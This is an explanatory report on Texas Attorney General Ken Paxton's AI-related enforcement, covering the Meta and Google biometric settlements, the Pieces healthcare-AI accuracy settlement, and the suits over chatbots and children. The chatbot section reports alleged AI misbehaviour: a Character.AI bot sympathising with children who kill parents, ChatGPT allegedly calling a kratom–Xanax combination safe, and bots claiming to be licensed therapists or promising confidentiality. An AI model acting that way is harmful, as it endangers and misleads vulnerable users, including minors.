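# Ken Paxton's AI enforcement actions as Texas Attorney General

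## Paxton's powers and the Meta and Google biometric settlements

Ken Paxton, a Republican, has been attorney general of Texas since 2015. The attorney general is the state's elected chief lawyer, who can investigate companies and sue them in the state's name. Paxton previously served in both chambers of the Texas Legislature. The Texas House impeached him in 2023 over allegations that he had misused the office to help an Austin developer; he denied wrongdoing, and the state Senate acquitted him. In 2026 he ran for the US Senate and lost on November 3 to the Democrat James Talarico (Radcliffe, 2026, *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough*). Nathan Johnson, who won the race to succeed Paxton, will be the first Democrat to lead the office in almost 30 years (Klibanoff, 2026, *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general's office in big upset*). He takes over in January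 2027.

Paxton took most of his actions on AI before Texas's AI act came into force in January 2026. His lawyers relied on a 1973 consumer-protection statute, a 2009 biometric statute and two newer laws on privacy and children. Their largest recoveries were $1.4 billion from Meta, over facial-recognition software, and $1.375 billion from Google, over facial and voice data, location tracking and private browsing.

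### The laws and the investigative power

Paxton relies most on the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), which bans "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in trade. The act allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and an enhanced penalty of up to $250,000 where the conduct targeted elderly consumers. Private consumers who sue over one of the deceptive practices listed in the act must show that they relied on it and were harmed as a result. On the state's reading, the attorney general doesn't have to show either. The act lets him sue when a suit is in the public interest, and his petitions state that Texas "is not required to allege injuries" to seek civil penalties.

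Bracewell and Syed (2026) explain in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* that any public statement that departs from a company's practice can therefore count as a violation, whether or not a customer ever read it. In its suit against the gaming platform Roblox, the state relied partly on a 2009 blog post. Bracewell and Syed's law firm, Yetter Coleman, represented Google against Texas, so they are hardly neutral, but they take the state's theory from its own petitions. AI companies publish many statements about how safe, accurate and private their products are, and under this theory all of them are potential evidence.

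The Texas Supreme Court has not decided how broadly the theory applies. TikTok has argued that people who use a free app have bought nothing and so are not "consumers" under the act. An intermediate court rejected its petition in January 2026. The maker of a free chatbot could make the same argument.

Before suing, the attorney general can issue a civil investigative demand (CID), a formal order to hand over documents or answer questions. The recipient may ask a district court to narrow the demand or set it aside. In March 2026 the Texas Supreme Court made such challenges harder in a case unrelated to technology. PFLAG, a nonprofit that supports LGBTQ+ people and their families, had joined a lawsuit against Texas's ban on gender-transition treatment for minors. Its executive director said in an affidavit that families were asking about "alternative avenues to maintain care in Texas." Paxton's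 office suspected doctors of disguising banned treatments in their insurance billing, and it demanded the documents behind the affidavit. It soon agreed that PFLAG could black out its members' identities. A Travis County judge still blocked most of the original demand, in part because the office had not produced evidence that PFLAG was likely to hold anything relevant.

The Texas Supreme Court reversed in *Office of the Attorney General v. PFLAG, Inc.* Chief Justice Blacklock wrote that "belief—not proof—will suffice." To issue a demand, the office needs a reasonable basis for believing that the recipient may have relevant material. Once a judge finds such a basis, the judge may not ask whether the belief is correct or the investigation looks promising. The office also does not have to show that it was already investigating before it sent the demand.

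Recipients keep some protections. The office must name the statute at issue and describe what it wants with reasonable specificity. Recipients can still object on grounds of privilege or undue burden, and a judge can still throw out a demand that is arbitrary, harassing or punitive. The office may not disclose what it receives without consent unless disclosure is necessary to enforce the DTPA. Blacklock also left open whether an aggressive enough demand could amount to an unconstitutional search. But a company now has little to gain at this stage from arguing in court that an investigation is baseless. Regulatory Oversight expects early disputes over CIDs to center on privilege and burden instead.

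The attorney general can also enforce three statutes narrower than the DTPA, which George and Newman describe in *Taking Stock of the Texas AG's New Focus on Privacy, Technology*. One of them, the Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act (CUBI), covers fingerprints, retina and iris scans, voiceprints and records of hand or face geometry. A company must inform people and get their consent before capturing any of these for a commercial purpose. It may share the data only in limited cases, and it must generally destroy the data within a year after the reason for collecting it ends. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $25,000. Illinois has a similar law that lets individuals sue, and class actions there have produced large settlements. In Texas, only the attorney general can sue, and none did until 2022.

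The Texas Data Privacy and Security Act (TDPSA), in force since July 2024, is the state's general privacy law. It lets Texans find out whether a business is processing their data, correct or delete that data, and opt out of its sale, of targeted advertising and of certain kinds of profiling. Businesses need a person's consent to process sensitive data, including biometrics. Violations that a business fails to cure carry a penalty of up to $7,500 each.

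The Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act applies to services on which users meet, make profiles and post. Such a service must register each user's age, may not share or sell a minor's personal information without a parent's consent, and must give parents tools to supervise the account. The state enforces the act through the DTPA, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. A federal court blocked parts of the act in August 2024 and February 2025, including its rules on content filtering, age verification and targeted advertising, and the state appealed. The orders did not block the provisions on data sharing and parental tools, which Paxton used in his first suit under the act, against TikTok.

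### The privacy and technology team

In June 2024 Paxton set up a team within his Consumer Protection Division to enforce these laws. Its stated purpose was to protect Texans' sensitive data from "illegal exploitation by Tech, AI, and Other Companies." By early 2025 it had more than ten lawyers, according to George and Newman. After the team's first year, the Attorney General's office reported that it had investigated the data practices of more than 200 companies and sent dozens of violation notices under the TDPSA. A new complaints portal had received over 2,000 submissions.

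The announcement mentioned AI, but AI makes up a small part of that record. The office's list of results includes a settlement with a healthcare AI company, an investigation of the chatbot service Character.AI and action against a Chinese AI company. Most of the rest concerns data brokers, carmakers and social networks. The list also includes the Meta and Google settlements, although Paxton filed those cases in 2022, two years before the team existed, and hired private firms to work on them.

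### Meta and face recognition

In 2011 Facebook, as Meta was then called, introduced Tag Suggestions. The feature, which was on by default, ran face-recognition software on uploaded photos and recorded the geometry of the faces in them. The software could then recognize the same person in later uploads and suggest a name for the user to "tag." Winston & Strawn reported when the case began that Texas had alleged in its complaint that the company captured the faces of up to 20.5 million Texans this way.

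Paxton sued Meta in Harrison County on February 14, 2022, in the first lawsuit brought under CUBI. The state alleged that Meta had captured face geometry without informed consent, disclosed it to others and failed to destroy it in time, and that its statements about the feature had violated the DTPA. As Vinson & Elkins' *Texas Biometrics Case Highlights Need for Consent* recounts, the state also accused Meta of using photos of users and non-users to train its face-recognition program, DeepFace, and so of building an AI empire on data that Texans had never agreed to give.

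The state asked for $25,000 for each CUBI violation and $10,000 for each DTPA violation. If each of 20.5 million faces counted as one CUBI violation, the maximum penalty would exceed $500 billion. No judge was likely to award that much, but per-violation penalties can expose a company with a large user base to very large liability.

Meta called the suit "without merit," Insurance Journal's *Texas Sues Facebook Parent Meta Over Facial Recognition* (2022) reported. The company said it had complied with CUBI and had been clear with users about the feature. It objected to the timing, since Texas sued only after a California court approved Meta's $650 million settlement of a class action under the Illinois law. It also said the state was overreaching by seeking an injunction, according to Biometric Update's *Meta's $1.4B settlement in Texas biometric data privacy lawsuit approved*. That last objection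 was partly justified, because Meta had announced in November 2021, before the suit, that it was shutting the system down and deleting its face data on more than a billion people.

Texas and Meta settled on July 30, 2024, for $1.4 billion, and Meta did not admit wrongdoing. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Meta owed $500 million within about a month and $225 million a year from 2025 to 2028. The last two payments therefore fall due under Paxton's successor. The money goes to the state, but Paxton's office did not say at the time whether it would enter the general fund.

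The office of the Texas Attorney General said it had secured the settlement "to stop the company's practice" of capturing biometric data, but Meta had stopped running the feature more than two years earlier. The judgment added an order not to violate CUBI or the DTPA with biometric data in future, and a procedure for new products. The Texas Tribune reported that Meta must notify the attorney general of activities that may fall under the biometric laws. *Don't Mess With Texas* (2024), a more detailed account by the law firm ZwillGen, describes notice as optional. The procedure it describes restricts the state at least as much as Meta. If Meta gives notice and the attorney general does not object, he can object later only if circumstances materially change or Meta's disclosure proves materially false or misleading. If Meta gives no notice, the attorney general must warn it and allow 60 days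 for a cure before suing.

Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy group, praised the lawsuit and called it an outlier, saying states bring too few privacy cases. Its policy analyst Matt Schwartz warned that companies racing to build large AI models want more and more personal data.

On May 20, 2026, Paxton opened an inquiry into Meta's AI glasses, which can record audio and video, and served a CID on the company, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026). His office is investigating whether Meta misled buyers by calling the product "designed for privacy" when, it alleges, a subcontractor in Kenya can see private material from the glasses. In August 2026, Paxton announced a settlement with Meta of over $1 billion, separate from the biometric one, over children's use of its social networks (Klibanoff, 2026).

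### Google: location, private browsing, faces and voices

Paxton brought two privacy suits against Google in 2022. In January he sued in Victoria County under the DTPA, alleging that Google had not fully disclosed how it collected users' location data. He later amended the suit to cover Incognito, the private-browsing mode of Google's Chrome browser. In October he sued in Midland County under CUBI and the DTPA, alleging that Google had used Google Photos, Google Assistant and the Nest Hub Max, a home display with a camera, to capture voiceprints and face geometry without notice and consent.

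Google denied wrongdoing, and in the Victoria County case it also argued that a Texas court could not hear the claim. A court generally has power over an out-of-state company only if the claim arises from something the company did in the state or aimed at it. On January 9, 2025, the Thirteenth Court of Appeals agreed with Google and dismissed the suit. The state had evidence that Google employees had directed the allegedly misleading statements from afar, but the judges held that this was not enough. The state petitioned the Texas Supreme Court for review in February.

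Google settled before the higher court decided the point. On May 9, 2025, it agreed in principle to pay $1.375 billion to end both cases, and the deal was final by November, according to Norton Rose Fulbright (2025), the law firm that had represented the state. Google paid almost as much as Meta even though it had won the dismissal of one suit. The appeals ruling remains useful to other defendants whose staff write their public statements outside Texas, including many AI companies. Bracewell and Syed note that the office dropped a suit against one television maker in December 2025 after the company raised a similar objection, but before the judge ruled.

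Google spokesperson José Castañeda told ProPublica that the settlement would contain no new restrictions on the company's practices. In 2022 a coalition of 40 states, without Texas, settled similar location-tracking claims against Google for $392 million, less than a third of what Texas later got on its own. But those states also obtained new disclosures to users, limits on sharing location data with advertisers and an annual compliance report. Doug Peterson, then the Republican attorney general of Nebraska and one of the coalition's leaders, said the penalty had been a secondary goal. Nebraska's share was $11.9 million.

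### Objections to the method, and the office's replies

Company lawyers object first to how broadly Paxton reads the DTPA. They argue that if the statute covers any public statement and requires no injured customer, the state has a claim against nearly any firm with a website. Bracewell and Syed add that the office has included DTPA counts in suits that are mainly about other things. The state relies on the statute's text, which requires consumers to show reliance and harm but requires the attorney general to show that a suit is in the public interest. That is a fair reading, but the big technology cases have tended to settle before anyone litigates the penalties, so judges have had few chances to define its limits.

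Paxton's office often files suit outside Houston, Dallas, San Antonio and Austin. It brought the Roblox case in King County, which has about 265 residents. Bracewell and Syed think the vivid language of the petitions will appeal to juries in such places. The state often argues that a company has "done business" in a county if its platform is available there. But TikTok got its case moved from Galveston to Travis County by arguing that having users in a place is not enough.

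The best-supported objection concerns the private lawyers. Paxton hired outside firms for the Meta and Google cases on contingency, so they would be paid only if the state recovered money. ProPublica found that under the usual contract, a firm gets the lesser of a percentage of the recovery and four times its hourly billings. In the Meta case, Keller Postman could have claimed up to 11 percent, or $154 million, and billed $97 million. Its co-lead counsel, Zina Bash, had been a senior lawyer in Paxton's office. One day of her work on the case cost the state $24,570, compared with $641 at her old salary.

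Keller Postman and McKool Smith together billed $136 million in fees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Keller Postman, McKool Smith Bill Texas $136 Million in Meta Win* (2024). According to ProPublica, the state paid the two firms $143 million. Norton Rose Fulbright billed $156.5 million for the Google cases, including $77.3 million for the biometric suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Norton Rose Fulbright Bills Texas $156 Million in Google Win* (2026). Private lawyers received about 11% of the money recovered in the two settlements.

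Texas law does not require competitive bids for such contracts, and the office had no bid documents. Norton Rose Fulbright's lead lawyer on the Google cases gave Paxton's campaign $5,000 on three occasions, two of them within 16 days of signing a contract with the office. Paxton's office has approved 13 contingent-fee contracts since 2015. The attorneys general of California and New York approved none in the same period, and Pennsylvania's signed one. Chris Toth, a former executive director of the National Association of Attorneys General, asked why an office with more than 700 lawyers needs outside help. Senator John Cornyn, a former Texas attorney general, said Paxton drove his best people away after senior aides reported him to the FBI in 2020. Cornyn was then running against Paxton in a Republican primary, but the timing is consistent with his explanation. Paxton signed no contingent-fee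 contracts in his first five years and began within months of the aides' complaint.

Paxton's defence is that companies of this size have "practically unlimited resources that would swamp most legal teams." A spokesperson added that contingent-fee settlements had brought in more than $2 billion and that the state "could not have gotten a better return on its investment." In financial terms, that claim is hard to dispute, because Texas kept nearly nine-tenths of the money and took little risk of paying for a loss.

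Darren McCarty, who ran civil litigation for Paxton and was among the aides who reported him, argues that lawyers whose pay depends on the size of a settlement will focus on the money and neglect terms that change what a company does. The Google settlement seems largely to fit his argument. The Meta settlement is weaker evidence for it, because the company had already switched off the feature at issue, leaving less conduct to change.

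## Pieces Technologies and the accuracy of healthcare AI

On September 18, 2024, seven weeks after the Meta settlement, Paxton announced an agreement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells generative AI to hospitals. Pieces paid nothing but agreed to rules on how it may advertise its products' accuracy and what it must tell customers. McCarty thinks contingency lawyers neglect this kind of result.

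The dispute was over whether Pieces' software made severe errors at a rate below 1 in 100,000, as the company advertised. Paxton's office called that rate "likely inaccurate." In their statements about the agreement, neither side gave the data needed to determine whether it was accurate.

### The software and the claim

Pieces' software works inside a hospital's electronic health record, where it summarizes a patient's data and drafts documents that doctors and nurses would otherwise write, such as progress notes and discharge summaries. Pieces had recently reported producing more than 5.4 million inpatient summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time.

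A hallucination in such a summary might be a drug the patient never took or a test nobody ran, and a doctor coming on shift may have no reason to doubt it. Pieces advertised to hospitals a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same limit.

Both rates cover only the worst errors, which readers could easily miss. In its press release, the Office of the Texas Attorney General (2024) described the figure as "an error rate or 'severe hallucination rate.'" The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* then reported a claimed error rate of less than 1 per 100,000, with no mention of severity. If a trade journal could mistake the number for an overall error rate, so could a hospital buyer, which helps the state's case.

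### How the state used the DTPA

Although the company was receiving patient records, the state based its allegations on the DTPA rather than a privacy law, treating the hallucination rate as a sales claim. Goodwin's *Texas AG Reaches First-of-Its-Kind Settlement With Healthcare AI Company* (2024) explains that the act prohibits, among other things, knowingly making a material misrepresentation about a service to win a contract.

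The buyers were hospitals, so the state was applying a consumer law to marketing between businesses. The case concerned the public because medical staff would use the summaries to treat patients. Under the DTPA, Paxton's office didn't need to find a hospital that had relied on the accuracy figure or a patient harmed by a bad summary, and it didn't announce that it had found either.

The office also published no error rate of its own. Its press release said the investigation had found that Pieces "made deceptive claims." The agreement uses more cautious wording. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) quotes it as alleging that the company's statements "may have violated the DTPA."

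Confidentiality may partly explain the silence, since the office generally can't disclose what a company hands over in response to a civil investigative demand. The office could still have said what kind of evidence it had. Outsiders can't tell whether investigators found severe errors in the summaries or found only that Pieces could not back up its figure. The second finding would be enough to call the advertising unsubstantiated, but it would not show that the software was less accurate than Pieces claimed.

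Paxton used the case to warn the industry. He said companies that sell AI for high-risk settings "owe it to the public and to their clients to be ..." about risks, limitations and appropriate use, and he called anything less "irresponsible." He also told hospitals to consider whether AI products are appropriate and to train their employees accordingly, which puts some of the responsibility on the buyer.

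### What it would take to prove the number

If the advertised rate counts severe errors per summary, a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 allows at most 54 severe errors in 5.4 million summaries.

A company would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries, and find no severe error, to say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000. If the rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding no severe error in *n* summaries would be (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* reaches about 300,000. By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate after *n* checks with no severe error is about 3/*n*.

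One severe error in the sample would raise the requirement to roughly 474,000 summaries. Reviewers who caught only half of the severe errors would have to check twice as many. Checking 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take one clinician about 12 years of full-time work.

Pieces had produced enough summaries to do this, since 300,000 is less than 6% of 5.4 million. In its public reply to Paxton, the company did not say how many summaries it had checked or who had checked them. A company could instead count the errors that hospital staff happen to report, which would be far cheaper but would miss every error that nobody noticed.

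Disproving the claim would have been much easier. If the real rate were 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 summaries would have a 95% chance of containing at least one severe error, compared with under 3% if Pieces was right. A panel of doctors could have run this test in a few weeks, but the office did not say whether anyone tried.

The calculation also depends on the rate's unit, which the state did not give when it quoted the figure. In one study, AI-drafted notes averaged 29 sentences. If Pieces counted errors per sentence instead of per summary, and its summaries averaged the same length, 5.4 million summaries would contain about 156 million sentences, and the same ceiling would allow about 1,560 severe errors instead of 54.

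### Error rates that researchers have measured

In that study, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 450 notes from transcripts of simulated primary-care consultations. Two doctors checked each of the 12,999 sentences against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors found hallucinations in 191 sentences, or 1.47%. They rated 84 of these as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Major hallucinations therefore appeared in about one sentence in 155, which is about 650 times the maximum rate Pieces claimed, if Pieces was also counting sentences.

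The comparison is somewhat unfair to Pieces. Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments to test what reduced or increased errors, so their average includes poor setups that no company would sell. In sets of 25 notes, major hallucinations ranged from 1 under one of the better prompts to 25 under a method that made the results worse. A well-tuned product could do much better than the average. Even so, one major error in 25 notes is a far higher rate than one in 100,000.

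The advertised number looks even more surprising when compared with human performance. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a 2026 study of patients with acute poisoning, compared 256 ward-round records by physicians with 256 by each of two AI models. Reviewers judged that 3.1% of DeepSeek's records and 2% of ChatGPT's had a high potential for harm, compared with 0.8% (2 records) of the physicians'. The task was harder than summarizing, because the records included clinical judgments such as how much nursing care a patient needed. But if Pieces meant anything similar by "severe," it was claiming that its product made such errors hundreds of times less often than those physicians did.

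Pieces may well have meant something else by "severe." Asgari and colleagues call an error major if it *could* change a patient's care. Abridge, which sells similar software, reserves "major" for claims that would "most likely" have a negative impact on care or that carry a non-trivial chance of substantial harm. A mistake with a small chance of altering treatment could therefore be major under Asgari's definition and only moderate under Abridge's. A company can report a very low rate of "severe" errors for almost any product if it defines the word strictly enough.

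Researchers disagree on what counts as a hallucination, and many include any statement that the source doesn't directly support. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that this penalizes ordinary clinical inference, such as listing diabetes in a note because the patient takes insulin. Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies.

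A hallucination rate can also miss a large part of the danger, because a summary that leaves out an allergy may contain no false sentences. In the consultation notes, major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84.

### What Pieces agreed to

The agreement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, which under Texas law needs a district court's approval. The parties filed it in late August 2024, according to Rangel's *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (2024). National Law Review's *Texas AG’s Landmark AI Settlement* (2024) gives the fullest account of its terms.

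The first term covers advertising. Whenever Pieces uses a metric or benchmark to describe the output of its generative AI, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. If this rule had applied earlier, hospitals would have known what "severe" meant and what unit the company was counting.

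The second bans false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims about the products, including their accuracy, how Pieces tests and monitors them, and the data behind them. Pieces must also disclose any financial arrangement with people who endorse its products.

The third term requires Pieces to give every current and future customer documentation of known or "reasonably knowable" harmful uses and misuses. The documentation must describe the type of data or models used in training, the product's intended use, and its limitations, including the risk that an inaccurate output injures a patient. It must also give users the information they need to monitor for patterns of inaccuracy. This term is the most demanding because it applies whether or not Pieces advertises any figures.

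Pieces must tell its directors, relevant managers and any successor company about the assurance. It must also answer the state's written questions about compliance within 30 days, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). The assurance lasts five years. Pieces can ask for changes at any time, and after one year it can ask the state to end the assurance early, citing its own compliance or changes in regulation or technology.

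The assurance imposes no fine, although the DTPA allows civil penalties, and Pieces did not admit wrongdoing. The company also does not have to measure its error rate again or publish the result. Paxton's office said that Pieces had agreed "to accurately disclose the extent of its products' accuracy." That overstates the advertising term, which Pieces could satisfy by no longer quoting any metric.

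### The company's account

Pieces denied violating the DTPA and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also criticized the press release more strongly than is usual for a company that has just settled. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), Pieces said that the assurance "makes no mention of the safety of Pieces products" and that there was no evidence of any risk to the public. It said the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucination rates under its own severity-based classification system, and that it had signed to show leadership and transparency.

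The company has a point about tone, because the agreement used the phrase "may have violated" while the press release said "made deceptive claims," and the office announced no evidence of harm. The remark about safety is harder to accept, because the assurance requires Pieces to warn customers about risks to patients, including physical injury, even though it may not allege that the software is unsafe.

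Pieces also said that no industry-wide system existed for classifying hallucinations in inpatient summaries, and later research supports that claim. A review of 30 studies of medical summarization found only one that analyzed risks to patient safety. Bednarczyk et al. (May 2026) still described structured methods for assessing those risks as limited. But without a shared scale, a company has to build its own, and a buyer who sees only the resulting number cannot judge it. Pieces would have had a stronger defence if it had published its definitions with the rate from the beginning.

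### "First of its kind," and what came later

Paxton's office called the case a "first-of-its-kind" investigation of generative AI in healthcare. Rangel calls it the first settlement to follow an investigation into whether a company's advertised AI metrics were true. Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* calls it only a first for Texas. The narrow version of the claim is plausible, but the legal approach was not new. The Federal Trade Commission was already using similar federal law against AI companies and announced several more cases within days.

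The settlement is also a weak precedent, because no court decided whether the hallucination rate was deceptive. Its terms have been more useful as a guide. Singer and colleagues told companies to treat them as a sign of what state enforcers may expect from any generative AI business, and suggested that buyers base questions for vendors on them.

Smarter Technologies bought Pieces in September 2025, about when Pieces could first have asked to end the assurance early. The buyer is a Dallas company that automates hospital billing and a portfolio company of the investment firm New Mountain Capital, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*. By the time of the sale, Pieces' software had produced more than 10 million documents. Smarter Technologies combined it with its own billing software, so an error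 in a note can now affect what a hospital charges as well as how it treats a patient.

The assurance runs through 2029 unless the state has agreed to end it early. Smarter Technologies did not mention it when announcing the purchase. The company promised that the new product would ensure "every note is accurate," a bolder claim than the one that brought Pieces to Paxton's attention. The duty to disclose definitions and methods would probably not apply to that promise, because it contains no metric, but the ban on unsubstantiated accuracy claims could apply if the assurance binds the new owner's marketing.

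## Chatbots and children: Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI

After the Pieces agreement, Paxton's office turned to chatbots that children use. It investigated Character.AI and 14 other companies in December 2024, investigated Meta and, for a second time, Character.AI in August 2025, and sued OpenAI in October 2026. The alleged harms are far more serious than a misleading error rate, but the law is less settled. A federal court has blocked the part of the SCOPE Act that most directly addresses those harms.

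### The December 2024 investigations

Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters, many of them designed by other users. In early December 2024, the families of two Texas minors sued the company in federal court. They alleged that when a 17-year-old complained to one of its chatbots about limits on his screen time, the chatbot expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents.

Days later the Texas Attorney General announced investigations of Character.AI and other companies, including Reddit, Instagram and Discord, under the SCOPE Act and the TDPSA. The office cited the laws' rules on parental tools, notice and consent, and the sharing of minors' data, and said these protections "extend to how minors interact with AI products." Character.AI replied that it took users' safety seriously, welcomed working with regulators and was already preparing parental controls.

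The office's statement overstates the reach of the SCOPE Act. According to the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, the act generally covers only services that let users interact with each other, make profiles and post content for other users. Character.AI plausibly qualifies because its users publish characters for others to talk to, but a chatbot that each person uses alone would not. The TDPSA has no such condition, so it gave the office a stronger legal basis.

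Most of the SCOPE Act's duties also apply only to a "known minor," meaning someone who has registered an age under 18 or whose parent has contacted the company. A service must ask new account holders their age but generally doesn't have to check the answer. A 13-year-old who registers as an adult gets almost none of the act's protection until a parent contacts the company.

### The SCOPE Act in federal court

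The blocked provision would require a service to keep known minors away from content that promotes, glorifies or facilitates suicide, self-harm, substance abuse, bullying or sexual exploitation. The service would have to maintain a list of material to block, run filtering software and have people check that the software works.

Two technology trade groups challenged the act. On August 30, 2024, two days before it took effect, a federal district court in Austin blocked its filtering provision. The court held that the provision violated the First Amendment, was too vague and conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post.

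In February 2025, in a case that a student group and others had brought, the court also blocked three narrower rules:

- a ban on showing minors targeted advertising without a parent's consent
- a duty to try to keep ads for products that are illegal for minors away from them
- an age-verification rule for services on which more than a third of the material is obscene or harmful to minors

Paxton can still enforce the duty to register users' ages, the limits on collecting and sharing minors' data, and the requirement to give parents supervisory tools.

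Paxton's appeals produced a mixed ruling on July 24, 2026, from a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. Judge Douglas (2026), writing for the panel in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, upheld the block on the filtering provision because of Section 230, without deciding the constitutional questions. Texas had argued that it would be penalizing companies for breaking a statute, whether or not anyone's post had caused harm. Douglas answered that this reasoning would let states rewrite as statutes the tort claims that Section 230 bars.

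The panel would have lifted the other blocks. It held that the students and their co-plaintiffs couldn't challenge the advertising rules, because those rules bind platforms and the plaintiffs had not shown that platforms were likely to censor them in response. On age verification, the Supreme Court had upheld a similar Texas requirement for pornographic sites in 2025.

Judge James Ho dissented. *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas Is Marred* (Calvert, 2026) argues that Ho's position would undermine platforms' Section 230 protection. In August, Texas asked for a rehearing, contending that the act regulates companies' "own speech and expressive products" (MLex, *Texas asks US appeals court to revisit challenge to SCOPE Act*, 2026).

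In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026), the full Fifth Circuit agreed on October 28 to rehear the cases and vacated the panel's opinion. It did not set an argument date. The district court's injunctions should stay in force until the full court rules. But the challengers no longer defend the injunction against the age-verification rule, so that rule will probably return whatever happens to the rest.

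### Chatbots that pose as therapists

In August 2025 Paxton began investigating Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, Meta's tool for building custom chatbots. His office suspected that the companies were marketing chatbots to vulnerable people, including children, as a source of mental health care. It issued civil investigative demands (CIDs) to find out whether they had engaged in deceptive marketing, misrepresented their privacy practices or concealed how they used data, according to the law firm Hudson Cook.

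The office was concerned partly that a character could claim or imply that it was a licensed therapist when it had no license. The office also objected that chatbots promised confidentiality while the companies' terms gave the companies the right to log conversations and use them for targeted advertising and product development.

Both companies pointed to their disclaimers. Meta said it labels its AIs and tells people the AIs are not licensed professionals. Character.AI said it reminds users in every chat that the character is not a real person, and adds a further warning when a user creates a character with a word such as "therapist" or "doctor" in its name.

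A label at the top of the screen only partly answers the concern about credentials, because it may not do much for a child if the character says a few lines later that it has a license. The companies could also argue that users, who write many of the characters, are responsible for what those characters claim to be. Texas would reply that the companies' own models generated those claims.

The disclaimers don't address privacy. Investigators can compare a chatbot's promise of confidentiality with the company's terms and its handling of the data. On the state's reading of the DTPA, they don't need to find a child who believed the promise. If the office has evidence that chatbots routinely made such promises, the confidentiality claim is its better one.

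Neither investigation appears to have produced a public result against Character.AI. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) lists Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox, but not Character.AI, as companies Paxton had sued or settled with under consumer-protection law in the year before he sued OpenAI. The list is incomplete, since it also omits Discord, which Paxton investigated in 2024 and sued in May 2026 for allegedly exposing children to predators and deceiving users about safety (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, 13 months after Paxton began investigating the company.

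### The suit against OpenAI

Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on October 23, 2026, in Collin County, north of Dallas. The state's outside lawyers include Ashley Keller, whose firm worked on the Meta biometric case, and Tony Buzbee, who defended Paxton at his impeachment trial. Paxton filed the suit 11 days before the Senate election. OpenAI competes with Elon Musk, a major backer of Paxton's campaign.

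The petition has two counts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026). Under the DTPA, Texas alleges that OpenAI failed to warn people of ChatGPT's dangers and offered children unsuitable content without adequate age checks. It also alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT as reliable and safe when, the state says, it makes errors and promotes self-harm. Texas further accuses the company of presenting ChatGPT as having human emotions to win users' trust and keep them engaged.

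Texas alleges under the SCOPE Act that OpenAI has no age check "whatsoever" on the free version of ChatGPT and asks users of the paid version their age without verifying it. It also alleges that OpenAI does not verify who a child's parents are or give parents the tools the act requires.

The state supports these counts with incidents that were already the subject of other lawsuits. According to the petition, Sam Nelson, whom it describes as a Texas teenager, died in 2025 after ChatGPT told him he could safely combine kratom and Xanax. Texas also alleges that the man accused of killing two people in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University had asked ChatGPT questions beforehand. In a third incident, according to the state, an attacker shot and killed nine people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after extensive conversations with the chatbot. The Miami Herald reported that victims' families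 have alleged that OpenAI knew of that attacker's plans eight months in advance and did not warn the police.

Texas wants a jury trial, penalties of up to $10,000 for each DTPA violation, attorneys' fees and disgorgement, which would require OpenAI to hand over money it made through the alleged violations. The state says it is seeking more than $1,000,000, an amount that a hundred violations would reach at the maximum penalty, but this is a standard category in Texas pleadings and doesn't indicate how much OpenAI might have to pay.

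The proposed injunction would bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas. It would also stop the company from releasing any new model to Texans until "an independent third-party evaluator, approved by the Court," had reviewed its safety guardrails and approved the release.

OpenAI did not immediately respond to Klibanoff's request for comment, and no court had ruled on the allegations when Bot Mutiny described them the next day. After Florida made similar accusations in a June lawsuit, OpenAI said it had built a more protective version of ChatGPT for minors, a tool that predicts users' ages, and controls for parents, according to Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026). It said it puts users in the protective version when it isn't confident of their age. If those systems work as OpenAI describes, Texas will find it harder to prove that the company makes no serious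 effort to identify children, but the systems wouldn't excuse any misleading statements OpenAI made before introducing them.

### Weak points in the Texas case

The SCOPE Act count is the weaker one. The act covers services that connect users with one another, and people mostly use ChatGPT alone. Texas could point to the group chats OpenAI added in November 2025. But the act exempts a service that mainly provides content "generated or selected" by the company itself and has only incidental social features, which describes ChatGPT rather well.

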